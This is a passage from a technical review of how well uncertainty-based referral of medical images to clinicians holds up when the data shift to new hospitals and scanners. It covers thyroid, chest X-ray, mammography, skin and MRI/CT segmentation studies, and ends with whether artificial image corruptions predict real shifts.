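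Unlike most of the retinal models tested on Indian images, this ensemble became less certain at the new site. The threshold that should have retained half the images retained only 20.5%. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world data shifts, warns that it is difficult to keep to an intended referral rate when the data change. However, referring more images did not make the answers on the retained images reliable.

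The overall error rate on TN3K rose after referral because nearly all the benign calls, which were more reliable than the malignant ones, went to the radiologist. Before referral, the model called 356 images malignant and was wrong on 45.5% of them, and it called 258 benign and was wrong on 16.3%. At the 80% setting, it retained 221 of the malignant calls, with a lower error rate of 37.6%, but only six of the benign calls, all of them correct.

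The system sent a radiologist all 42 cancers that the model had called benign, so all 83 retained errors were false alarms. But it referred 252 of the model's 258 benign calls, and choosing that many at random would also have caught most of the missed cancers.

The result also depends heavily on the setting. At the 95% setting, the retained error on TN3K was 21.9% with 73.9% referred, far better than at 80%. This is probably because the team chose new probability cut-offs for each setting, and 400 images are too few to set them precisely. In cross-validation on the development data, the upper cut-off ranged from 0.55 to 0.92.

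Even on the internal test data, mutual information had a worse AURC than a score based on the ensemble's softmax confidence (0.045 against 0.031, where lower is better). Sadib and colleagues kept mutual information as their main score, including for the TN3K test, because they wanted to test disagreement between networks. A confidence-based rule might have done better on TN3K, but the internal result doesn't show that it would have.

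### Disease frequency and retained error

TN3K has a much smaller share of malignant nodules than TN5000. That alone changes the retained error, even if the model treats every malignant and every benign nodule exactly as before. Let π be the share of patients with the disease. Then:

retained error rate = (π × m + (1 − π) × f) ÷ (π × r₁ + (1 − π) × r₀)

Here r₁ and r₀ are the shares of ill and healthy patients the model retains, m is the share of ill patients it retains but misses, and f is the share of healthy patients it retains but wrongly flags.

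The model in the earlier example of changing disease frequency missed 20% of ill patients and raised a false alarm for 5% of healthy ones. Suppose it refers 20% of each group, and the referred cases include half of the missed patients and three fifths of the false alarms. Then m, the share of ill patients still missed, falls to 10%, and f, the share of healthy patients who still get a false alarm, falls to 2%.

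| Invented example, 1,000 patients | Errors before referral | Patients referred | Errors retained | Retained error rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home site, 100 ill | 65 | 200 | 28 of 800 | 3.5% | 46% |
| New site, 400 ill | 110 | 200 | 52 of 800 | 6.5% | 41% |

The error rate among retained cases nearly doubles, although the uncertainty score separates right from wrong answers equally well within each group. An evaluator who compared only these two error rates could wrongly blame the uncertainty score.

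The same calculation shows how much of the thyroid result can be explained by disease frequency. If 38.4% of the home images had shown malignant nodules, as in TN3K, the error before referral would have been 18.2% instead of 11.2%. The system would have referred 44% of the images, and the error on the remaining images would have been 11.7%. The relative reduction in error would have been 36% instead of 58%.

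On TN3K, error before referral rose by 22 percentage points, and retained error at the 80% setting rose by 32. Frequency therefore accounts for about 7 points of each increase. The rest must come from other differences, such as equipment, patients or image preparation. The software cropped each nodule using a rectangle in TN5000 and a traced outline in TN3K.

Sadib and colleagues calculated that 95% of biopsy recommendations would be right if 70% of nodules were malignant, but only 29% if 5% were. At 5% malignancy, using the rates for each class from the home site, the error on images that were not referred would be about 23%, compared with 25% before referral, and a radiologist would still have to read 58% of the images. A clinic that sees mostly benign nodules would therefore gain very little from this system, even if it used the same scanner.

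### Chest X-rays from several collections

Much of the recent work on chest X-rays uses only one hospital's collection, although several hospitals have released very large collections that seem ideal for testing referral. For example, *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Laksara and Thayasivam, 2025) compared Monte Carlo dropout with a nine-member ensemble on the American NIH ChestX-ray14 collection alone. Calibration error was 0.07 for the ensemble and 0.76 for dropout, but neither figure measures referral at another hospital.

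Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, applied a referral rule to three collections. They used the entropy of a single network's probability for each finding, which depends only on the network's confidence and involves no Bayesian sampling. They set a threshold for each finding on separate calibration images, then applied it to evaluation images. The table gives AUC before and after referral for two of the three collections.

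| Finding | NIH, AUC | NIH, referred | MIMIC-CXR, AUC | MIMIC-CXR, referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 68.7% → 70.9% | 25% | 82.7% → 83.2% | 3% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 80.9% → 78.6% | 46% | 90.7% → 91.1% | 3% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 69.1% → 67.9% | 29% | 75.2% → 75.4% | 1% |
| Consolidation | 73.3% → 68.0% | 43% | 82.9% → 83.0% | 2% |

On the third collection, PadChest, AUC rose for three findings and fell slightly for the fourth, with 15% to 36% referred.

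Aperstein and colleagues attribute the decline on NIH images to domain shift. That explanation is doubtful, because their network was pretrained on NIH and CheXpert images and then fine-tuned on equal numbers of images from each training collection. They also acknowledge that the study does not explicitly assess domain shift. The table therefore cannot be read as comparing a training site with a new one.

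The paper gives no error rates, so we cannot tell how many errors referral caught or calculate the relative error reduction. On the NIH images, the F1 score, which combines the share of ill patients detected with the share of alarms that are correct, rose for all four findings, while AUC fell for three. As in the retinal data, then, a fall in AUC among retained cases is not a clear sign that referral failed.

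The paper also overstates its main result. It reports that entropy-based referral raised average AUC from 0.79 to 0.83, but the mean of the four AUCs behind the second figure is 0.80.

A better model might help, but results on a developer's own data may not show which model is better at other sites. *Med-AR* (Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compared image encoders trained on X-rays and reports. The researchers measured excess AURC, which is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) minus the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same errors would give. An encoder trained to match images with reports did best on internal data from the researchers' company, Qure.ai. Encoders trained to generate text from images did better on PadChest, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The study set no referral threshold, so its results do not show what a hospital would gain from referral.

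### Labels drawn from radiology reports

Most labels in these collections come from software that reads the radiologist's report, because hundreds of thousands of X-rays are too many to regrade by hand. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) explains that the software used for CheXpert marks each of 14 observations as positive, negative or uncertain. Some observations stay blank because the report does not mention them. A model that correctly finds a small pool of fluid may therefore be counted as wrong because the radiologist left it out of the report.

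In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), Zhang, Lam and colleagues trained two networks on CheXpert and tested them on MIMIC-CXR. The AUC for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, fell from 0.935 to 0.810 with one network and from 0.914 to 0.836 with the other. But the CheXpert test used 202 images from the validation set, while the MIMIC-CXR labels came from software. *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies* (2019) reports that CheXpert's validation labels are majority votes of three radiologists, unlike the automatic labels used for training. The fall in AUC therefore combines a change of hospital with a change in how the correct answer was determined.

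Zhang and colleagues also counted uncertain labels as positive in training but left them out of the MIMIC-CXR test. This removed 133 of 1,835 images from the test for fluid around the lungs. The radiologist's report was noncommittal on these images, so they may be the ones that a good referral system should send to an expert.

Wrong labels can make referral look worse or better than it is. Suppose the software mislabels 5% of the retained images at random and the model is truly wrong on 3%. The measured retained error will be 7.7%, and no uncertainty score can remove the part due to random mislabelling. But labels may instead be wrong mostly on ambiguous images, which also tend to have high uncertainty. *Quantifying and Leveraging Classification Uncertainty for Chest Radiograph Assessment* (2019) reports that an uncertainty score could distinguish correct from incorrect labels, as judged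 by a consensus of radiologists. Referring such images lowers the measured error even where the model was right and the label wrong. A comparison between collections would be more convincing if the same radiologists graded a sample of retained images from each.

Zhang and colleagues examined confidence in wrong answers, using the plain output of a single network, but did not test referral. Temperature scaling fitted on CheXpert raised confidence in wrong answers on MIMIC-CXR in all four combinations of network and disease. For fluid around the lungs, it rose from 0.72 to 0.76 with one network and from 0.70 to 0.74 with the other.

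Temperature scaling keeps two-class confidences in the same order, so this harms referral only if the hospital keeps its old threshold. For example, a hospital that still refers every answer with a confidence below 0.75 would retain more errors after the scaling.

### Mammography at two new screening sites

The best evidence that referral can work at a new site comes from breast screening. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) trained a network on mammograms from six German screening sites, then tested it on other women from those sites and on women from two new ones. The data from the new sites contained 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. The researchers weighted the results to match the mix of cases in the screening programme.

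The system uses a malignancy score between 0 and 1, with no Bayesian estimate of uncertainty. It clears examinations that score below a lower threshold as normal, flags those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and refers the rest to the radiologist. Leibig and colleagues chose both thresholds on validation images from the six home sites. In the main configuration, they set the lower threshold for 97% sensitivity and the upper one for 98% specificity.

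The table compares the network working alone with the combined service, in which the radiologist's original decision stands for the referred examinations.

| Test sites | Cancers missed, network alone | Cancers missed, with referral | False alarms, network alone | False alarms, with referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six home sites | 15.8% | 10.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| Two new sites | 15.4% | 10.2% | 8.7% | 5.7% |

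Referral reduced missed cancers by 35% and false alarms by 41% where the network was developed, and reduced both by 34% at the new sites. The network correctly cleared 60.7% of normal examinations where it was developed and 63.0% at the new sites, so the radiologist read at most 39% and 37% of normal examinations, respectively.

These error rates include the radiologists' mistakes on referred cases, so they are not retained error rates. For the retained cases, the study reports AUC, which rose from 0.944 to 0.982 on internal data and from 0.951 to 0.982 at the new sites. The combined service did better than a single radiologist, who missed 12.8% of the cancers at the new sites and raised false alarms for 6.6% of the normal examinations.

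The shift was mild, however. All eight sites belong to the same national programme, and all the machines in the evaluation came from three manufacturers also represented in training. The network was slightly more accurate at the new sites than where it was trained, as in the 2017 test on Messidor. The thresholds carried over well, but the study does not show what happens when a different scanner or population makes the network less accurate.

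The study also counts only cancers that screening found, leaving out interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Some interval cancers are visible in hindsight on the earlier mammogram, and if the network had confidently cleared such an examination, the study would not have counted it as an error. The results come from a simulation on past examinations, and Vara, the company that funded the study, employed several of the researchers.

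A Dutch study by Verboom and colleagues (2025) did include interval cancers. It tested a commercial model from ScreenPoint Medical on 41,469 examinations with 332 cancers found by screening and 34 interval cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The referral rule used the entropy of the model's mean malignancy score for the most suspicious region. Radiologists still read 61.9% of the examinations. According to Healthcare in Europe, 6.6 cancers were detected and 23.7 women recalled per 1,000 examinations, similar to the rates when two radiologists read every case.

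These figures come from one country and include no comparison between a home site and a new one. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers probably would not apply directly to other countries, partly because American mammograms usually have a single reader.

### Skin images

Skin researchers have mostly studied referral separately from changes of clinic. *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification* (Chamarthi, 2023) tested methods that adapt a classifier to unlabelled images from a new source, using ten collections of magnified skin photographs. Adaptation generally made the classifiers better at telling melanomas from moles. The study had no referral rule, so it does not report the share of images referred or the error rate on those retained. Bungert and colleagues (2023) included skin images in a benchmark of confidence scores. The benchmark is of interest mainly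 because it compares artificial with real shifts.

Referral studies tend to use a single benchmark. Khan and Ahmad (2026), in *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, built a Bayesian-style ensemble that separates features of the lesion from hairs, gel bubbles, shadows and measurement marks. This design could help at a clinic with different equipment, but they evaluated it within the ISIC 2019 benchmark. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) reports 92.55% accuracy on one collection and leaves external validation and referral to future work.

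*Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* ranks images by a Bayesian network's uncertainty, refers those above a threshold to a dermatologist, and calculates the combined accuracy of the network and the dermatologist. It assumes that the dermatologist is right 60% to 80% of the time, depending on experience. If the network would be right on 75% of the referred images, referring them to a specialist who is right on 80% raises the combined accuracy, but referring them to a beginner who is right on 60% lowers it. The error rate on retained images is the same in both cases, so a clinic would also need to know how accurately its own doctors read the images it refers.

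## Segmentation of MRI and CT scans from other scanners

A segmentation model outlines an organ or a lesion by labeling each of a scan's millions of voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, as part of the structure or as background. Each label has its own uncertainty score, whereas a classifier gives one score for the whole image. Clinics refer a whole scan, or sometimes a single lesion, to a radiologist, who corrects the outline or draws a new one. The software therefore needs a rule for combining the voxel scores into one score for the scan or lesion.

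Referral also needs another definition of error, because few outlines are exactly right or completely wrong. Most researchers use the Dice score, which compares the model's outline with an expert's:

Dice = 2 × voxels inside both outlines ÷ (voxels inside the model's outline + voxels inside the expert's)

The Dice score is 1 when the outlines coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. If the model marks 100 voxels, the expert marks 120, and they share 88, Dice is (2 × 88) ÷ (100 + 120), or 0.8. The error of a scan is 1 − Dice, and the retained error is the average error over the retained scans.

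The same boundary error lowers Dice more for small structures. Suppose a model draws its outline one voxel too far in on every side. Dice is then 0.84 for a cube-shaped lesion 20 voxels wide and 0.36 for one 5 voxels wide. Dice can therefore be lower at a hospital whose patients have smaller lesions, even if the model places the edges just as precisely there.

### From voxels to one score per scan

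The simplest referral rule averages predictive entropy over all voxels. But entropy is usually high along the edge of a structure, where even experts draw the boundary slightly differently. A large organ has more edge, so it tends to raise the average.

| Invented example | Large organ, good outline | Small organ, failed outline |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain voxels at the edge, 0.5 bits each | 60,000 | 6,000 |
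| Uncertain voxels elsewhere, 0.9 bits each | 0 | 10,000 |
| Mean entropy, all voxels | 0.0038 bits | 0.0015 bits |
| Mean entropy away from the edge | 0 bits | 0.0011 bits |
| Average Dice between ensemble members | 0.97 | 0.60 |

Mean entropy would send the large organ to the radiologist first, although its outline is good, and the failed outline would stay in use.

Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested three remedies that need no further training. One leaves out a band four voxels wide around the edge before averaging, which puts the two scans in the example in the right order. Another moves a block 10 voxels wide across the scan and uses the score of the least certain block. The third, pairwise Dice, does not use entropy. It calculates Dice between the outlines from every pair of networks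 in an ensemble, which means ten pairs for five networks, and averages the results. Pairwise Dice penalizes disagreement more heavily in small structures, but the error measure it is meant to predict does too.

They also tested methods that learn from home cases to recognize poor outlines. One uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict Dice from five features: the mean confidence inside, outside and along the edge of the outline, its size, and the number of separate pieces. Another, quality regression, trains a second network to predict Dice from the scan and the outline.

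### Hearts, prostates, lungs, brains and kidneys

Zenk and colleagues compared the methods on five public collections of 3D scans and on one set of 2D brain images with artificial corruptions.

| Structure | Training scans | Home test scans | Shifted test scans | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, MRI | 190 | 60 | 390 | Three other scanner manufacturers |
| Prostate, MRI | 26 | 6 | 86 | Five other sources |
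| COVID-19 lung lesions, CT | 160 | 39 | 70 | Two other sources |
| Brain tumour, MRI | 235 | 50 | 50 | More low-grade tumours |
| Kidney tumour, CT | 367 | 122 | 0 | Nothing |

The team trained U-Nets, the standard networks for segmentation, and calculated one AURC over scans from both the training sources and new ones. A lower AURC is better. Scans from new scanners or institutions make up 87% of the heart test set and 93% of the prostate test set, so the results for these two organs mostly describe performance on scans from new sources.

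| Model and score | Heart | Prostate | Lung lesions | Brain tumour | Kidney tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, mean entropy | 0.148 | 0.273 | 0.365 | 0.201 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble, mean entropy | 0.138 | 0.234 | 0.331 | 0.166 | 0.143 |
| Ensemble, entropy away from edges | 0.125 | 0.234 | 0.303 | 0.136 | 0.137 |
| Ensemble, least certain block | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.353 | 0.140 | 0.133 |
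| Ensemble, random forest | 0.125 | 0.365 | 0.254 | 0.115 | 0.104 |
| Ensemble, quality regression | 0.131 | 0.302 | 0.298 | 0.110 | 0.091 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, pairwise Dice | 0.128 | 0.248 | 0.251 | 0.113 | 0.089 |
| Ensemble, pairwise Dice | 0.118 | 0.230 | 0.240 | 0.105 | 0.084 |

Pairwise Dice between ensemble members was the most dependable score, with the lowest AURC on all five collections. For lung lesions, its AURC of 0.240 means that Dice on the retained scans was 0.76, averaged over all referral rates. With the mean entropy of a single network, that average was about 0.64. Part of this difference comes from the ensemble's slightly better outlines, but the ensemble rows all use the same outlines, so the differences between them come only from the score.

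Among the ensembles, the advantage of pairwise Dice over mean entropy was large for lung lesions and both kinds of tumour, small for the heart, and negligible for the prostate. This is probably because mean entropy can be high simply when a structure is large, and tumours and lung lesions vary much more in size than hearts and prostates. For kidney tumours, the rank correlation between confidence and error, ideally −1, was 0.00 for the ensemble's mean entropy and −0.75 for pairwise Dice. The kidney collection involves no change of site, so the largest gains provide little evidence about new scanners.

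The methods that learned from home cases did well on brain and kidney tumours but were clearly worse than mean entropy on the prostate, where they had only 26 scans to learn from. Some of the new prostate scans also used an endorectal coil, a receiver placed in the rectum, which none of the training scans had. The coil changes the image so much that some outlines failed completely. The ensemble's outlines often differed from one another on these scans, so pairwise Dice could still flag them.

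On the heart scans, the networks made errors even where the anatomy was clearly visible, and they often disagreed where the segmentation was wrong. But in one kidney scan, all five networks outlined the same masses outside the kidneys, so pairwise Dice did not flag the error.

The ranking of the methods stayed much the same when Zenk and colleagues measured errors by surface distance instead of overlap. They set no referral threshold, so the study does not show how many scans a clinic would have to send to a radiologist. They also did not test large pretrained segmentation models. The members of an ensemble of such models might disagree less, or in different places, than U-Nets trained on a few hundred scans.

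### Good outlines from unfamiliar scanners

The comparison also included González and colleagues' method for lung lesions, which measures how far the network's internal features for a scan lie from those for the training scans. It was the best method for recognizing unfamiliar scans in most of the collections where the source changed. But it was no better at finding poor outlines on heart and prostate scans than the mean entropy of the same single network. Its AURCs were 0.150 for heart and 0.337 for prostate, against 0.148 and 0.273 for mean entropy. Many scans from new scanners had good outlines and some from the training source had poor ones, so referring unfamiliar scans meant referring patients whose outlines were good and missing some whose outlines were poor.

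*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) tested how well networks segment multiple sclerosis lesions in brain MRI scans from unfamiliar scanners. The scans came from six cities, and experts had outlined the white matter lesions in them. The researchers left out one city at a time, trained an ensemble of five U-Nets on the others, and tested it on both the left-out city and test scans from the training cities.

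Their measure is a normalized Dice score. Ordinary Dice tends to be higher in patients with more lesion tissue, so the normalized version rescales each patient's count of false-positive voxels as if lesions filled 0.1% of every brain.

| City left out | Scanner | Score in home cities | Score in the city left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rennes | Siemens Verio | 68.0% | 72.5% |
| Bordeaux | GE Discovery | 66.3% | 72.7% |
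| Lyon | Siemens Aera and Philips Ingenia | 65.2% | 70.7% |
| Best (Netherlands) | Philips Medical | 66.7% | 58.4% |
| Ljubljana | Siemens Magnetom Trio | 68.9% | 50.9% |

In three of the five tests, the ensemble scored higher on scans from the unfamiliar city than on scans from the cities it had trained on. One of the three was Bordeaux, which has the only GE scanner in the collection, so the ensemble had never trained on scans from that manufacturer. The Bordeaux result comes from only eight scans, but a system that referred every scan from an unknown scanner would have sent all eight to a radiologist despite their higher average score.

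Several things can keep a network's outlines accurate when the scanner changes. The team had already brought all the scans to the same resolution, reduced the noise and corrected gradual changes in brightness. A network also needs contrast between a lesion and the surrounding tissue, which can remain even if the scan as a whole looks different. The three French cities also took part in the same project, with seven experts outlining the lesions, so a network trained on two of the cities had probably learned the outlining conventions used in the third.

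Some scans are also hard to segment for reasons other than being new to the model. A model trained only on Ljubljana scans reached 57.0% in Ljubljana but between 66.0% and 70.3% in the French cities. Part of the poor result in Ljubljana would therefore remain even with a model trained on scans from the same hospital. Disagreement between experts does not seem to be the cause, since the Ljubljana raters agreed with each other more (Dice 0.78) than the raters of the French scans did (0.71).

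### Multiple sclerosis lesions in Ljubljana and Lausanne

For the benchmark, Malinin and colleagues chose the three French cities and Best as home sites, with 33 training scans and 33 test scans. The new sites were Ljubljana, with 25 scans, and Lausanne, with 74.

The evaluation used retention curves to judge the uncertainty estimates. The software ranks the voxels of one scan by uncertainty, replaces the predictions for the most uncertain ones with the expert's labels, and recalculates the normalized Dice score as the share of replaced voxels grows. R-AUC summarizes the curve as the area between it and a perfect score, so lower is better. The curve simulates a radiologist correcting the most uncertain parts of every scan, but it does not show which patients to refer.

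| Ensemble | Score, home | Score, Ljubljana | Score, Lausanne | R-AUC, home | R-AUC, Ljubljana | R-AUC, Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 68.9% | 50.9% | 57.5% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| U-Net with Monte Carlo dropout | 61.8% | 44.7% | 50.1% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 7.9% |
| UNETR | 71.4% | 53.5% | 59.5% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 2.9% |

The outlines and the retention curves got much worse at the new sites. UNETR, which replaces the first half of a U-Net with a transformer, improved the outlines by only two or three points over the plain U-Net, but cut R-AUC by more than 60% everywhere. Most of that reduction must come from better ranking of the voxels by uncertainty. Even so, UNETR's R-AUC in Lausanne was more than four times as high as at the original sites.

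All three ensembles outlined lesions better in Lausanne than in Ljubljana, but their R-AUC was also higher in Lausanne. Better outlines at a new hospital therefore do not guarantee that the remaining errors will be easier to find. Lesion size may be part of the reason. The published totals imply an average of about 0.19 ml per lesion in the home test scans, 0.12 ml in Ljubljana and 0.06 ml in Lausanne. If a network confidently misses a tiny lesion, the lesion's voxels rank low in uncertainty, so the radiologist would correct them late or never.

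The U-Net ensemble did better in Lausanne when its training data included scans from Ljubljana and left out those from one of the other cities. It scored between 61.9% and 66.5% there, and its R-AUC fell from 7.4% to between 3.2% and 4.7%. Ljubljana and Lausanne used the same model of scanner, so the improvement may be due more to the matching scanners than to the more varied training data.

R-AUC can overstate how good an uncertainty score is. Most of a brain scan is healthy tissue that the network labels correctly and confidently, so almost any sensible score beats a random order by a wide margin. Zenk and colleagues add that once the expert's labels have replaced many predictions, these perfect labels dominate the average and confident errors barely affect it.

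### Uncertainty for single lesions

Neurologists count lesions as well as measuring their volume, so the software could also refer individual lesions. *Exploring Uncertainty Measures in Deep Networks for Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Detection* (2018) describes an early method, which adds up the logarithms of the voxel uncertainties inside a lesion. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so each additional voxel lowers the total. If each voxel has an uncertainty of 0.1, a lesion of 10 voxels scores −10 and one of 100 voxels scores −100, using logarithms to base 10. Small lesions therefore tend to rank as the most uncertain, whereas large structures do when the measure is mean entropy over a whole scan. In the 2018 experiments, excluding uncertain predictions helped with small lesions for every measure of voxel uncertainty tested.

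Molchanova, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Novel structural-scale uncertainty measures and error retention curves*, compared outlines instead. For each lesion, they divided the volume shared by the ensemble's outline and one member's by the volume the two cover together, averaged this over the five members, and subtracted the result from 1. They tested the score on the 33 home scans and the 25 Ljubljana scans from Shifts 2.0, without separating the two groups.

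The measure was the F1 score for detecting lesions, averaged as the software removed false lesions in order of uncertainty. Disagreement about the lesion's outline scored 0.427, mean entropy within the lesion scored 0.426, and sums of logarithms scored lowest. The difference between the first two was statistically significant but is too small to matter to a clinic. A perfect ranking would have scored only 0.432, because a lesion that the model misses has no outline and therefore no uncertainty score. Referring doubtful lesions cannot recover missed ones, so a radiologist would have to search the rest of the scan for them.

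Lesion uncertainty also reflects features other than error. *Interpretability of Uncertainty* (2024) examined lesions in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and found higher uncertainty for elongated, irregular lesions and lower uncertainty for lesions with bright voxels. Uncertainty also depended on the quality of the prediction, but the fitted model explained only about 66% of the variation in uncertainty. A scanner that changes how bright lesions appear could therefore change which ones go to the radiologist, even if the outlines remain equally good.

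### Throat tumours with thresholds from the home data

In *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification for image segmentation with probabilistic deep learning*, Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues (2023) tested referral of whole patients, including with thresholds fixed on home data. They trained models to outline tumours of the oropharynx, the middle part of the throat, for radiotherapy. The training set was PET/CT scans, which combine an image of the anatomy with one of metabolic activity, of 224 patients from a public competition. The test set was 67 patients from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas.

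Experts often disagree about the edges of these tumours, with an average Dice of 0.61 between them. The team's dropout ensemble, which runs each of five networks 60 times, had a median Dice of 0.82 in cross-validation and 0.78 at MD Anderson. A plain deep ensemble of five networks did almost as well.

The researchers left out pairwise Dice because the dropout ensemble produces 300 outlines per patient, which would require 44,850 comparisons. The deep ensemble would have needed only ten. The researchers' best score was the coefficient of variation of the tumour volume, the standard deviation of the outlined volumes divided by their mean. It is quick to calculate, but it cannot detect disagreement between outlines that are equal in volume but in different places.

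They then removed patients one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, until a tenth were left, and plotted Dice for the rest. With nearly every uncertainty score, the remaining outlines were better on average. The area under this curve, where higher is better, was 0.783 for variation in volume with the dropout ensemble. Expected entropy within the tumour reached only 0.734. When about 35% of the patients had been referred to the expert using this score, average Dice on the rest was lower than with no referral.

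In a test closer to clinical use, the researchers took thresholds that corresponded to a Dice of 0.80, 0.85 or 0.90 on the home validation scans and applied them unchanged at MD Anderson.

| Dice at home for the threshold | Dropout ensemble, volume variation: retained | Mean Dice | Deep ensemble, predictive entropy: retained | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 67 of 67 | 0.720 | 67 of 67 | 0.716 |
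| 0.85 | 47 of 67 | 0.769 | 56 of 67 | 0.751 |
| 0.90 | 2 of 67 | 0.876 | 13 of 67 | 0.805 |

Referral selected poorer outlines. With the middle threshold and variation in volume as the uncertainty measure, the 20 referred patients had an average Dice of about 0.60, against 0.77 for the rest. But the remaining outlines were worse than expected from the home data, and the strictest threshold referred almost all patients.

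Sahlsten and colleagues also counted an outline as inaccurate if its Dice was below 0.61, the level of agreement between experts, and set a matching uncertainty threshold on the home data. Using variation in volume as the measure of uncertainty, they classified 87% of patients correctly, with accurate outlines marked as certain and inaccurate ones as uncertain. The published proportions imply that 12 of the 67 outlines were inaccurate, so marking every outline as certain would have scored 82%. Referral sent five patients to the expert and caught four of the 12 inaccurate outlines, leaving eight among the 62 retained.

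The few referrals based on the score were well chosen, but the threshold set on the home data missed two thirds of the failures. The researchers had also cropped every scan to a box centred on the expert's outline, which made the tumour easier to find than it would be in a clinic.

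## Whether artificial image corruptions predict results on real shifts

Testing a model at another site requires images from that site and an expert's reading of each one. Developers who have neither often use software to alter their own test images and check whether the model still works.

### How a corruption test works

The developer takes labelled test images from the home site, adds an artificial corruption such as noise, blur or a change in brightness, and runs the model on them without retraining it. Each corruption has a setting for its severity. One way to reduce contrast, for example, is to move every pixel towards the average brightness of the image:

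new intensity = μ + γ × (old intensity − μ)

Here μ is the mean intensity of the image and γ is the contrast factor. If the mean is 100 and γ is 0.4, a pixel of intensity 160 becomes 124 and a pixel of intensity 40 becomes 76. Hendrycks and Dietterich published a set of such functions in 2019, each with five levels of severity, and used them to make CIFAR-10-C.

The original and corrupted test sets contain the same patients, so the disease mix and the graders stay the same, and any additional error comes from the change to the image. The labels remain valid unless a corruption is strong enough to erase the finding. Developers can also raise the severity of a corruption step by step to see where referral stops working.

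A corrupted image still comes from the home site's patients and equipment. Testing on corrupted images can stand in for testing at another hospital only if the results are similar. They might be similar in how far performance falls, which method does best, or what kind of mistakes the model makes.

### Corrupted photographs and the reputation of ensembles

A test on artificially corrupted images did much to establish the belief that ensembles cope best with unfamiliar data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and the larger photograph collection ImageNet, then tested them on 16 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Under strong corruption, ensembles of ten networks had the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error, and ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. Size alone did not explain the advantage,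 because single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium and strong corruption. Temperature scaling kept calibration error low under weak corruption, but the error grew considerably with severity.

In that study, mean-field variational inference gave better probabilities than ensembles and the other methods when the researchers rotated handwritten digits strongly or moved them far sideways. It was also confidently wrong much less often, although it had the lowest accuracy on unaltered digits. Mean-field inference also did unusually well on Indian images in the RETINA benchmark, where someone relying on the results on photographs would have chosen a different method.

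*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison on real shifts, using six datasets from the WILDS collection. Ensembling generally improved accuracy and calibration there too. The exception was fine-tuning large language models, where ensembles did badly and variational inference on the last layer was far more accurate. The good reputation of ensembles is therefore partly justified on real data, although this study focused on calibration, not referral.

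### Nine uncertainty scores on four biomedical tasks

A direct comparison needs the same methods and tasks under both artificial and real shifts. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) make this comparison in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, using chest X-rays, magnified skin photographs, fluorescence images of cells, and CT scans of lung nodules. They corrupted the images with brightness changes, motion blur, elastic distortion and Gaussian noise, at several levels.

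For the real shifts, they left part of the data out of training and tested on it:

- For X-rays, they left out either the NIH or the CheXpert collection.
- For skin, they left out images from either Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York or Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. In a separate test, they left out two types of lesion, one benign and one malignant.
- For cells, they left out 10 of 51 imaging batches. This is a real acquisition shift, but not a change of hospital.
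- For lung nodules, they left out nodules with a spiky surface or with low texture. These tests change the appearance of the disease and not the site.

Two of the nine scores, softmax confidence and entropy, come from a single pass through an ordinary network. Three use Monte Carlo dropout: the averaged softmax confidence, predictive entropy and expected entropy. The other four need special training. ConfidNet adds a second network that estimates how much probability the classifier gave to the correct class. A method by DeVries and Taylor trains a separate confidence output. DeepGamblers trains the network with an option to withhold its answer. Bungert and colleagues took two scores from this network, the value of that option and the dropout-averaged softmax confidence.

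The table gives AURC (lower is better) for plain softmax confidence.

| Task | Unshifted | Corrupted | New source | Unfamiliar disease types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 49.3% |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3% | 55.6% | 32.4% | not tested |
| Lung nodules | 6.7% | 8.2% | not tested | 12.1% |

No other method beat softmax confidence across all these conditions. Averaging it over dropout passes gave the best results overall, but the improvement was usually less than a point. Bungert and colleagues concluded that none of the nine scores could reliably prevent confident errors.

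The skin results, however, can't be used to judge dropout. Softmax confidence, entropy and all three dropout scores have the same AURC to three digits in every skin test. Softmax confidence and entropy are expected to match when there are two classes, but dropout should have changed the figures at least slightly, so it was probably inactive in that network.

### The size of the drop

Artificial corruptions poorly predicted how much AURC would worsen under real shifts. On X-rays, AURC rose by 3.3 points under corruptions, less than half the 7.8-point rise on images from a new collection. On cell images, it rose by 42.3 points under corruptions, more than twice the 19.1-point rise on new batches.

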